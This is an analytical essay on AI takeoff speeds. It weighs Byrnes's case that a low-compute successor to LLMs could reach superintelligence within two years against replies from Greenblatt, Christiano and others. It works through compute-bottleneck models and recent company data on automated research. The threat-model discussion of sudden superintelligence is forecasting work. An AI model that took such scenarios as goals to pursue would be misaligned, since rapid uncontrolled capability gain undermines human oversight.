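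The results are modest. World Labs admits that models like its own show what a viewer would see but lack a deeper understanding of physics, so a city that looks perfect from above falls apart when someone tries to drive through it. A robot using V-JEPA 2, a model that Meta built on LeCun's design, could move objects it had never seen before. But Tech Times reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 found models of this kind still brittle. Unreasonable Labs' system proposed a strong, flexible sheet patterned on a butterfly's wing, but a reporter for Transformer then got a similar design from an ordinary LLM. None of these companies has yet shown the kind of result from which Byrnes would start counting.

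Oak Lab aims to build a system with a trillion parameters that learns continuously and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. A single H100 GPU draws up to 700 watts. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview by Sequoia Capital, one of the lab's investors, the founders argue that the world is far too complex for any simulator, so an agent has to keep learning while it works. If they are right, their successor to today's methods could not speed up most of its training by using a simulation, and its progress would depend on how fast it could gather real experience.

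The more compute a new method takes, the more money it needs before it has proved itself. At today's prices, even Keen's first $20 million would have paid for more than 70 runs that each used Greenblatt's compute figure for a human lifetime, so a small company could test a cheap successor thoroughly. Only the best-funded companies could afford Greenblatt's crude first version.

Some ideas need almost no money. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program with no neural network that solves 13% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a set of coloured-grid pattern puzzles. Each puzzle takes 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and costs $0.000035. The program matches some of the best contest entries of 2025 at less than a five-thousandth of the cost, though leading LLMs now score far higher. It is only a proof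 of concept, and Case and Danger don't want the field to go back to purely symbolic methods. But it shows how a cheap, unusual method can make progress and still look unimpressive next to an LLM.

Researchers' attention may be scarcer than money. Carmack said in 2023 that AI was "awash in capital, compute, and data" but still driven by fashions that might delay breakthroughs, according to Dallas Innovates. Sutton made the same complaint about fashions in a 2025 interview with Patel. Both had an interest in saying so, but diffusion models fit their complaint, because few people worked on them for five years while a rival method was in favour. Capsule networks, however, had plenty of attention from the start and still failed.

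If LLMs stalled, many researchers would look for alternatives, so neglected methods would get more attention just when a successor was needed. Outsiders might still find it hard to follow the progress of these methods. Begeek's *World models* (2026) reports that even partners and suppliers of the world-model start-ups sometimes don't know what the start-ups are building, apparently because the companies fear competitors will copy them. A company could therefore develop a method well beyond what its last little-known paper described before anyone outside knew that it worked.

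## The argument for a takeoff within two years, and the replies

Byrnes thinks that even the developers of a successor might get little warning. In *Foom & Doom 1*, which he published in June 2025, he argues that a small group could take a new method from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence in two years or less. His argument has four premises:

1. A fairly simple learning algorithm underlies human intelligence, and LLMs don't have it.
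2. The algorithm needs very little compute.
3. It doesn't get its abilities by imitating people.
4. Any obstacle that would keep it from superintelligence would also keep it from doing anything impressive.

He concludes that perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work separate the first impressive result from superintelligence, and that this work would take between zero and two years.

Byrnes starts counting when a new method becomes "impressive", meaning that it helps with AI research, opens up large new markets or at least seems visibly intelligent, so that many people expect it to lead to AGI soon. LLMs passed that point long ago. Until a successor does, he expects it to be about as well known as probabilistic programming is today, a technique that most people ignore despite a few commercial uses and some enthusiastic supporters. By superintelligence he means a system that can figure out almost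 anything much better and faster than people can, even if it starts with no knowledge of the subject. For example, it might become a leading expert on cryptocurrency after a day of reading and experiments.

The low end of his range is zero because a single training run might pass both thresholds in the same week. At the high end, 15 people working for two years would supply the 30 person-years.

Byrnes contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research. By his account, it takes millions of person-years to cross the same gap. The scenario still puts the main milestones only months apart. A formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* explains how both takeoffs can be fast:

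rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. If the gap takes 3 million person-years to cross, 3 million automated researchers could cross it in a year. If it takes 30 person-years, 30 people could cross it in the same time. *AI 2027* relies on enormous optimization power, while Byrnes relies on low recalcitrance, so his takeoff doesn't require AI that improves itself. He thinks self-improving AI would come too, but by the time a system was excellent at AI research, he thinks it would already be excellent at nearly everything else.

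### Whether intelligence has a simple core

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million similar units, each with around six layers of neurons, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm from a random start. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, and evolution changed them only a little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. People have since learned to farm, do science and build rockets without a redesign of the brain. Byrnes likewise expects a successor to be one general design that learns each job for itself, while other people expect AI to need research and development for each new kind of work, even if AI does the research.

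Greenblatt thinks turning a simple core into a working system could still take a long time. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of an LLM, but researchers needed many years to get from there to today's models. He also thinks the brain is far more complex than an LLM, and that a program only as complex as an LLM's learning algorithm would perform much worse than a brain. Byrnes answers that people easily overstate the brain's complexity. In a note he added to his post in July 2026, he says that to the extent that LLMs improved through a long series of small gains, they did so because they depend heavily on data and compute, and that a brain-like AGI would not depend on them so heavily.

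The missing part could also be a short list of hard ideas. One commenter imagined that the brain relies on 20 innovations, which would easily fit in the genome. Researchers might find a few, build an early AGI, and then spend years looking for the rest. The commenter argued that each innovation should be useful on its own, because evolution works through small changes that each have to help, but conceded that one of the 20 might provide most of the benefit.

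Another commenter replied with the example of a steam engine. Engineers developed it step by step from cruder machines that also worked, but someone who copies a modern engine one piece at a time may find that nothing moves until the last piece is in place. The commenter also suggested that rat brains may already contain all the important ideas. Evolution then had to provide a larger brain with enough blood vessels and protect it from cancer, whereas a researcher could change one number in a program and buy more chips.

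The steam engine shows that copying a brain could go this way, but most researchers improve a program by testing one change at a time and keeping what helps, which is closer to what evolution does. Byrnes's own reply is stronger. He says that a brain-like system missing an essential part couldn't do anything that LLMs can't, so it wouldn't count as impressive yet. A program with a mouse's abilities might help to control robots, but it couldn't do the programming and office work that LLMs already do. Each of the 20 steps could be useful to an animal, but people choosing between AI products could still fail to notice most of them.

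Another objection is that today's AI may already have the core. Mamba and several other designs perform about as well as the transformer. One commenter took this as a sign that scale matters more than design, and cited Beren Millidge's claim that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". If Millidge is right, Byrnes's first premise is false, and there may be no dramatically better algorithm to find. Someone else replied that the designs might share a limit because they all take the same general approach.

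### Whether weaker versions would come first

Greenblatt expects developers to have a weaker version of any new method before they have the full one, probably on a very large cluster. They might combine it with LLMs, so its first effects would look like a continuation of existing progress. Byrnes doubts that this combination would work. He thinks LLMs lack the cortex's part of the brain's method, and that their developers already know about the other useful parts, such as learning from errors in predicted reward.

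A commenter who has modelled the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, suspects instead that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, and that LLMs lack an equivalent of the structures below it. If so, AGI would look like an LLM with some additions. Its developers could use almost everything the LLM industry has built, and they would have something useful to sell at every stage.

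Christiano made an earlier version of Greenblatt's objection in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AGI first. That system would already transform the economy and give its owners great military power. He proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, several times the usual rate. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects that economic growth is an overrated measure of the pace of AI progress.

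Christiano had to explain why chimpanzees, whose brains are similar to ours, have far less than 10% of our influence on the world. He answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. Developers try to make AI useful, so he expected its usefulness to grow more steadily.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long predicted a sudden takeoff, attacked this argument in a published exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He accepted that there is always an earlier system that is slightly worse, but denied that it must have nearly as much effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but those were not machines that flew 80% slower. Nobody launched a currency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and got 10% of its transactions.

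His clearest example is a nuclear reactor, in which each neutron leads on average to k more. Starting with 1,000 neutrons, the number after 10,000 generations is

1,000 × k<sup>10,000</sup>

With k at 0.999, fewer than one neutron is left, compared with about 22 million at 1.001. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI could cross a similar threshold, where a tiny difference in design would have an enormous effect.

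Christiano replied that AI would speed up research by degrees. At some point, people working with AI would make progress twice as fast as before. Six months later the speed might double again, and three months after that it might double once more. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, all the later ones together would take

6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months

Even this gradual process could therefore finish within about a year of the first doubling if nothing else delayed it. Christiano said in 2018 that the main disagreement was about what would happen before superintelligence. He expected the world to be changing rapidly by then, while Yudkowsky thought regulation and slow adoption could keep the economy close to normal until superintelligence arrived.

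Their exchange about neglected technology matters most for a successor. Yudkowsky imagined an AI system that starts working only when its developers learn of one technique, such as batch normalisation, which keeps the signals in a network at a steady size. Christiano said this happens all the time to individual projects but not to the leading ones, because the leaders have already found the easy improvements. He agreed that technologies are easier to improve when people have spent little on them. He thought AlphaGo made such rapid progress because a large laboratory had taken over a problem on which lone programmers had led the work, though he put even that jump at a few years' progress.

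Christiano expected companies to have spent trillions of dollars on the relevant technology by the time it became dangerous. That may be true of LLMs, but the best-known companies working on alternatives have raised only a few billion. If one of their methods began to work, the first large laboratory to take an interest might still find many easy improvements. His argument for a gradual takeoff is therefore weaker for an obscure successor than for LLMs, although much of it would still apply if the successor were an LLM with additions.

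Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano thought a slow takeoff more likely but gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews the arguments for a large, sudden jump and finds none that makes one more likely than in technologies generally, where such jumps are very rare, though it treats the question as open.

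Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He thinks a less extreme jump, worth at least two years of normal AI progress, is more likely. He gives that about a 10% chance of happening before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% at any point before extremely powerful superintelligence. The 3% scenario is much more extreme than Byrnes's forecast requires, since 15 people using 100 chips over two years would also confirm that forecast.

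Greenblatt also sees the huge investment in AI as mild evidence for a gradual takeoff, because the gradual view predicted it and the sudden view made no prediction. He thinks it should shift the odds toward a gradual takeoff by a factor of about two. Someone who had given a sudden takeoff a 90% chance, or odds of nine to one, would then give it odds of nine to two, or 82%. But most of this money has gone to LLMs. Byrnes expects LLMs to be cheap and widespread when a successor arrives, so their success is weak evidence of how suddenly another method would improve.

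Byrnes doubts that developers would release weaker versions of a successor. If the method ran on a few chips, they wouldn't need revenue to buy more, and their engineers could achieve more by improving the system than by preparing it for customers. AMI Labs has over a billion dollars from investors and no plans for revenue, which shows that even a company with that much investment can work this way for a while. Developers could also choose to go slowly, but Byrnes thinks that would require one group to have a large lead and keep its algorithm secret, and that it would realistically add only months.

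### What Go suggests about the human range

Byrnes compares a successor to AlphaZero. He says it took a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled player, but very little more to make it far better than any person. He sees no reason for a system that reaches human level without copying people to stop there. One commenter replied that people learn faster when others can teach them, so a successor that learned from people might also slow down once it had caught up with its teachers.

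Greenblatt used AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, to estimate how much more compute a program needs to get from skilled to superhuman play. After 15 hours of one training run, the program had an Elo rating (a score based on game results) of 2,400, about the level of the thousandth-best human player. After 40 hours, with a little less than three times as much compute, it had reached 4,000, somewhat better than the best human.

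To compare this with other skills, Greenblatt converts the ratings into standard deviations, which measure how far a player is from the average. He assumes that between 100,000 and a million people play Go seriously, which puts the program's gain at about 1.9 standard deviations. At that rate, ten times the compute would add about four. He thinks the true gain is probably lower, because comparing two moments in one run can make progress look too fast. The final version of AlphaGo Zero used a larger network and trained for much longer. He settles on two to four standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute.

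On this scale, a skilled player is about 2 standard deviations above the median, the best human is at 4.5, and a program at 7.5 is clearly superhuman. Going from 2 to 7.5 takes

10<sup>5.5 ÷ gain per tenfold increase</sup>

times as much compute. That comes to about 24 times with a gain of four standard deviations and 560 times with a gain of two. Greenblatt gives a rounder range of 30 to 300 times.

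For AI in general, he expects a tenfold increase in effective compute to bring a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations at the point where AI matches the best people. This estimate comes from Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, which he describes as more speculative and confusing than his usual posts. At that rate, going from skilled to clearly superhuman would take about 38,000 times as much compute. He thinks a gain of four to six standard deviations is possible but unlikely, and in that case AI would pass through the human range in months or even weeks.

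The table applies these rates to two successors. The first reaches the level of a skilled person with 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, as in Byrnes's estimate. The second is Greenblatt's crude first version, which matches top experts with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and has only three standard deviations left to gain. The times are how long a clearly superhuman run would take at a site that supplies 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP a month, the estimate for Colossus 2 used earlier.

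| Successor | Gain of 4 per tenfold | Gain of 2 | Gain of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's estimate | 26 minutes | 10 hours | 4 weeks |
| Greenblatt's crude first version | 2 months | 1 year | 10 years |

If Byrnes is right about compute, even Greenblatt's most pessimistic rate would hardly delay a takeoff, as long as the developers could rent a large site. But if Greenblatt is right, the crude version could spend a year or more near the top of the human range, and better algorithms would have to make up for the shortage of chips. Byrnes's argument therefore depends heavily on the second premise. Go is also an unusually favourable case, since a program can play millions of games and always learns who won. The table leaves out the long waits for results that progress in medicine or business would involve.

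Greenblatt adds that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. Byrnes accepts this but compares those earlier programs to LLMs, which he says are already within the human range in many respects. He compares the new method to AlphaGo and its successors, and says it would overtake LLMs as AlphaGo overtook the older Go programs.

Greenblatt points out that this comparison supports a different scenario from Byrnes's. LLMs would first automate a large share of human work. A new method would then need a year or two, and vast computing resources, to beat the best people. Byrnes had called the comparison imperfect, and it fits his timing better than his claim that a small group could do it cheaply.

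### Naming the obstacle

Byrnes argues from his fourth premise that anyone who expects a gradual takeoff has to name something that lets the new method do impressive things on the way to AGI but then keeps it from superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He says he can't see what that could be.

Part of the challenge concerns the advantages a successor could have over a person. It could have more neurons than a human brain, run faster, care more about ideas than about status, and make copies of itself that share what they learn. Greenblatt agrees that these advantages leave a lot of room above the human level. Someone who follows Christiano could say that developers would use the advantages early to make up for other weaknesses, so they wouldn't produce a sudden jump later. An AI with poor judgement might still be useful if it worked 100 times as fast as a person.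 Byrnes replies that this can't be true of every advantage at once, because if speed and copying are easy to add, something else must be holding the system back.

The table tests the obstacles discussed so far.

| Possible obstacle | Would it let the method impress people first? | Would it then cause years of delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, if a crude version works on a large cluster | Yes, if that version already fills the largest sites |
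| Data | Yes, in software or mathematics, where practice is quick | Only in fields with slow real-world results |
| Tuning | Yes, if small models work well | Only if each trial needs a large cluster |
| Software and chips | Yes, if slow code is good enough at first | Code takes months; new chips take years, but only a compute-hungry method would need to wait for them |
| Experiments | Yes, if early ideas are easy to test | Yes, if later tests are slow and must run in sequence |

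Four of the five depend largely on how much compute the first version needs. Greenblatt's answer to the challenge also depends on this. He expects the method to take a long time to improve from 1,000 times less efficient than the brain to equally efficient, and during that time developers would be limited by how quickly they can use more chips or the world can make them. The successor Byrnes describes would avoid most of this because its first version would need so little compute.

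Data is the exception, but it might not meet Byrnes's challenge. A system that had to wait a year for a drug trial could still be superintelligent by his definition, since it could work out what to test and learn from the outcome faster than any person. The wait would limit what the system could do in its first years more than it would limit its intelligence.

Slow experiments are harder for Byrnes to dismiss. If a full training run takes two weeks, as he expects, developers can complete 52 runs one after another in two years. Suppose they still lack 20 ideas, and finding each one takes five runs, with every run planned from the result of the last. That makes 100 runs, or almost four years, however many people and chips they have. If tests lasting a day were good enough, the same work would take 100 days. Byrnes expects plenty of obvious improvements that developers can test in parallel with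 little compute, but a method that looks useless until it is nearly finished would also be hard to judge from short tests.

The commenter with the list of 20 had proposed missing ideas as the obstacle. A system built with only some of the ideas might be extremely expensive to run, or only as capable as an unskilled worker. Byrnes answers that neuroscientists have written about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain. He expects that once researchers understood the brain's main algorithm, they could find whatever else they needed in those papers. Greenblatt considers this possible but unlikely, at least before AI can automate AI research. The papers have not been enough for researchers to work out the main algorithm, and Byrnes himself says there are dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do. Understanding the main algorithm might make the details easier to interpret,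 but nobody can tell in advance how much easier.

The challenge also puts too much weight on whether people can name the obstacle today. LLMs became impressive years ago, yet Byrnes himself believes they will never reach superintelligence. He can explain this by their reliance on human text, but other researchers still disagree about whether that is a limit. People are therefore unlikely to be able to list the limits of a method that nobody has invented yet.

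### The Riemann hypothesis and the role of LLMs

People often tell Byrnes that if a much more powerful algorithm existed, someone would have found it already. In 2025 he answered by comparing the missing algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had not proved despite a $1 million prize and the promise of lasting fame. He added that the proof might still be simple, since many proofs that look elegant afterwards took a great deal of work to find.

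The Riemann hypothesis is no longer an open problem. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, the company's LLM, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

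Byrnes's original point still holds, since a valuable result went unproved for 167 years. His suggestion that the answer might be simple is harder to judge. The proof that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified had 17 million lines. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) describes a 76,000-line version posted five days later. Lean proofs include many steps that mathematicians would leave out, so neither figure shows how complicated the main idea is.

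The proof is a bigger problem for Byrnes's claims about LLMs. He expected them to help researchers find the next method the way PyTorch or Google does, and did not think they would ever become autonomous researchers comparable to people. No search engine has outpaced a mathematician on a problem of this kind. The result may also count against his view that LLMs can't build new concepts on other new concepts for long, depending on how many of the concepts came from Alpöge.

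However, an LLM can use Lean to check each step of a proof immediately, while the only way to test a new learning algorithm is to train something with it. If the algorithm looks unimpressive until it is almost complete, an LLM would get little useful feedback while developing it. It would help if training took little compute, because agents could then run thousands of small tests without a large cluster.

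Byrnes also said that it might not matter to his argument if LLMs found the new method by themselves, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards. That reply still supports his prediction of a short takeoff. If LLMs can do much of the remaining 30 person-years of work, the takeoff might even be shorter than he expects, with training runs taking up most of the time. The reply is weaker support for his prediction that a small, little-known group would find the method first. The companies with the strongest LLMs also have the largest clusters, so they could search for a new method with thousands of agents and try a crude version at full scale as soon as they found one.

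Better LLMs also delay the start of Byrnes's two-year period, because a successor won't attract much attention until it does something that LLMs can't, which is harder now than it was in June 2025. The more LLMs can do, the closer a successor must be to superintelligence before anyone calls it impressive. So his two-year limit could prove correct even if the new method had taken many years to improve from the level of an unskilled worker to that of a leading mathematician.

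## Estimating the length of a takeoff from its bottlenecks

Forecasts of one year and of more than ten can come from the same short calculation. Suppose the first working version of a successor is 1,000 times less efficient than it needs to be, as Greenblatt expects, and the takeoff lasts until better algorithms and extra chips have together made up the difference. That takes about ten doublings, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024:

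years = log<sub>2</sub>(gap ÷ initial jump in compute) ÷ (doublings of efficiency a year + doublings of compute a year)

The initial jump is the factor by which the developers can immediately increase their compute. It equals 1 if they already have all the compute they can get. The rates below come from LLMs, whose training efficiency has doubled about every 8 months, or every 13 months at a fixed amount of compute.

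| How developers close the gap | Time |
|---|---|
| Better algorithms only, doubling efficiency every 8 months | 6.6 years |
| Better algorithms only, doubling efficiency every 13 months | 10.8 years |
| Every 8 months, with four times as much compute each year | 2.8 years |
| The same, after a 30-fold jump in compute at the start | 1.4 years |
| A 1,000-fold jump in compute at the start | One training run |
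| 30 person-years of work, shared among 30 people | 1 year |

The 6.6-year figure is probably too low. It assumes that compute stays fixed, but the 8-month rate comes from a period when compute was growing quickly and many new ideas worked better in larger models. According to Forethought, the results of Gundlach and colleagues imply that algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025, but would have become only 155 times as efficient if every run had stayed at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. The 13-month rate is therefore the better fit for fixed compute and gives an estimate of 10.8 years without new chips, while the 8-month rate fits growing compute and gives 2.8 years with them.

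Fourfold growth in compute is close to the recent trend. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites 4.5-fold annual growth in the compute behind the largest training runs, but expects about 3.5-fold in future. Spending was growing 2.6-fold a year, and each dollar bought about 1.35 times as much computation as the year before. Some of the earlier growth came from longer training runs, which can't keep getting longer. Redwood Research also expects growth to slow around 2029, when investors or chip factories reach their limits. If compute stopped growing after two years, about three doublings would remain. At 13 months each, they would take another 3.2 years, extending the takeoff from 2.8 years to about 5.2.

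If LLMs stalled, compute might stop growing even sooner. The successor's developers would then depend on existing chips, and the size of the initial jump would matter most. A 1,000-fold jump could take Byrnes's successor less than a day at the largest site, but a run 1,000 times larger than Greenblatt's crude first version would take about 31 years there.

The one-year figure in the last row comes from Byrnes's upper estimate of the work that remains after the first impressive result and does not depend on the 1,000-fold gap. It assumes that 30 people can divide the work evenly and never wait for an experiment.

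### Why the rates for LLMs may not apply

Even the 13-month doubling time is due almost entirely to one change, the replacement of LSTMs by transformers. Forethought notes that efficiency at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP would have doubled far more slowly without it. A successor might go through several changes this important or none in its first few years.

These rates also measure only how well models predict text. Redwood Research guesses that if one counts reinforcement learning, better data and other improvements, algorithms were improving about 4.5-fold a year in 2025, compared with 3-fold for text prediction alone. Multiplied by 3.5-fold annual growth in compute, that gives about 16-fold a year, which would close the gap in 2.5 years. But some of those improvements, such as better training environments, took much paid human work that a successor's developers might have to repeat.

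LLM developers also kept hiring. After ChatGPT came out, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold per year, so a steady rate of improvement took a rapidly growing number of people. A team of 15 working on an obscure method couldn't match that effort, but it would still be looking for the easiest improvements to its method, a stage LLM developers passed years ago.

### Whether AI could do the research faster

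AI systems could supply far more research labour than any company could hire, but they would still need research compute to test their ideas. Research compute is the computation used for experiments, rather than for the final training run or serving users. If its supply were fixed, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe this with a production function, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. Let A be the quality of the algorithms, K the research compute and L the research labour, including AI. Then

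rate of change of A = θ × A<sup>φ</sup> × F(K, L)<sup>λ</sup>

F(K, L) is the effective research effort, and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, so each further 1% improvement takes more effort than the last. If φ is above 1, ideas get easier to find. The exponent λ is at most 1 and is lower when people working in parallel duplicate each other's work.

The effort itself is

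F = [γ × K<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − γ) × L<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

where γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily labour can replace compute. With σ near zero, the scarcer input sets the pace, like the researchers and chips in the example with 100 experiments. With σ above 1, a company that is short of chips can make up for it with more thought, for instance by choosing its experiments more carefully. At exactly 1 the formula becomes K<sup>γ</sup> × L<sup>1−γ</sup>.

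Suppose the two weights are equal, compute is fixed and AI multiplies research labour by 100. The last column applies the result to the 10.8-year takeoff, assuming ideas get no harder to find (φ = 1) and nobody duplicates work (λ = 1).

| σ | Increase in research effort | Time to close the 1,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 5.5 years |
| 1 | 10-fold | 1.1 years |
| 2 | 30-fold | 4 months |

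With σ at 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double the effort. Duplicated work would lengthen all of these times. If λ were 0.5, for example, the four months would become two years.

The table assumes a single increase in labour, but better algorithms also make AI cheaper to run, so the same chips can run more AI researchers, who improve the algorithms further. Whitfill and Wu worked out when this feedback leads to explosive growth, in which progress keeps accelerating without any new chips:

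- if σ is below 1, φ must be above 1
- if σ equals 1, φ + (1 − γ)λ must be above 1
- if σ is above 1, φ + λ must be above 1

For example, with φ at 0.5, λ at 0.6 and equal weights, growth is explosive only if σ is above 1. When σ is below 1, the fixed supply of chips caps F, so progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider it implausible that ideas get easier to find, because human researchers alone would then have been enough to cause explosive growth.

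A takeoff can be short without explosive growth, though, because it needs only ten doublings. With σ at 0.5, the extra labour in the table still cuts the time they take by five years.

### Two conflicting estimates

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their data had 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. If researchers' pay rises relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace labour with compute will use much more compute per researcher. When relative pay doubles, compute per researcher should grow by a factor of 2<sup>σ</sup>.

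Compute became far cheaper relative to pay over this period, and the companies used far more of it per researcher. This gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ, which would make labour and compute good substitutes, so AI researchers could get a lot done with a fixed supply of chips.

But the companies' models also grew, and an experiment on a small model may say little about a large one. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models:

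number of experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

where x is higher if researchers can learn from smaller runs. Although each FLOP got cheaper, models grew so quickly that the cost of a full-sized experiment rose faster than pay. The estimate for σ was now −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

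The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, based on a single report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-sized experiments constant, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so the equation's very close fit to the data is only weak evidence for it.

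The first estimate is shaky too. The staff counts include people who do no research, and many of the pay figures come from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu say that their other tests gave qualitatively similar results, but calculating the price of compute differently in one of them lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the value of 1 that separates substitutes from complements.

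A successor whose training runs need little compute would avoid much of this problem. If a full run takes 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the largest site could complete about 40,000 a month, so the developers would run out of ideas and people long before they ran out of compute for experiments. The same site could complete fewer than three training runs a month for Greenblatt's crude first version. Whitfill and Wu's first version therefore suits Byrnes's successor better, and their second suits Greenblatt's.

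For Byrnes's successor, even a low σ might slow research only a little at first. If σ is again 0.5 and the weights are equal, but there are initially 1,000 units of compute for each unit of labour instead of one, multiplying labour by 100 raises research effort about 91-fold rather than 2-fold. Compute would become scarce only after AI had supplied enough labour to use up the spare chips. However, the formula leaves out waiting time. Runs that depend on each other's results must happen one after another, whatever σ is.

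AI researchers might also raise x by getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. If runs a thousandth of the size were equally informative, the same chips would yield 1,000 times as many useful experiments. That would help the developers Greenblatt describes most. Such predictions would fail for a method that looks useless until it is nearly complete, as Byrnes expects, but the successor he describes would have little need for them.

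### Models of gradual automation

Whitfill and Wu start from the moment when AI can do everything a human researcher does. In other models, AI takes over research gradually. One of the best known is in Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), which measures the distance to AGI in compute and efficiency. It has no separate term for the wait until someone finds a new method, so it is a poor guide to a paradigm change.

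*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) builds on similar economic models but separates two ways AI can contribute more to research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. The distinction matters because a very large number of weak researchers can't always replace one good one. Tadepalli doubts, for example, that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

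Without new chips or new staff, progress can keep accelerating only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks very quickly, but the tasks people still have to do hold up progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so AI has less time for each.

Tadepalli measures both by their returns, meaning how many doublings they gain each time total research effort doubles. Returns above 1 keep the acceleration going. The efficiency figure uses logarithmic growth rates:

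efficiency returns = growth in efficiency ÷ growth in research staff = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Judging by how long METR's test tasks take people, each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work it couldn't do before. After removing the part of this growth that came from extra training compute, Tadepalli gets capability returns of 3.45.

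Both figures are above 1 but very uncertain. Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs at random from ranges meant to cover the published evidence, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of them. Tadepalli says the 49% isn't the probability of such an explosion, since the ranges are partly a matter of judgement. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the draws, and uncertainty about how fast it improves mattered more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

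The model counts the compute used to run AI researchers but not the compute used for experiments, which Tadepalli calls a major omission. The omission matters little for a successor that needs few chips to test, so in this respect the model fits Byrnes's case better than it fits LLMs. But its growth rates come from LLMs. If LLMs had stalled, their time horizon might no longer be growing, and efficiency would have to improve in a kind of system for which there are no data. In the model, AI also never does all of the research, so the model can't describe what would happen if a successor could.

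### What companies measured in autumn 2026

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much their own models help with research. *Research acceleration* (2026) describes OpenAI's progress up to August. AI agents worked the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. The number of experiments per researcher was higher than ever before, although researchers also had more compute. People still chose what to work on, and high-level planning made up very little of what agents wrote. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

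Newer figures from OpenAI, published in November in *The jagged frontier* (2026), show that by October agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to run models for users. An agent that can check training runs would be useful for almost any successor that trains on ordinary chips. The coding result is less encouraging, because an unfamiliar method would need a lot of new code.

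OpenAI, which aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, also expects compute to become a more important limit as AI removes others. Its researchers already seem to have plenty of uses for more compute. In August, new security rules cut the chips available to one group of reinforcement learning projects by 59% in a week, and other projects took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

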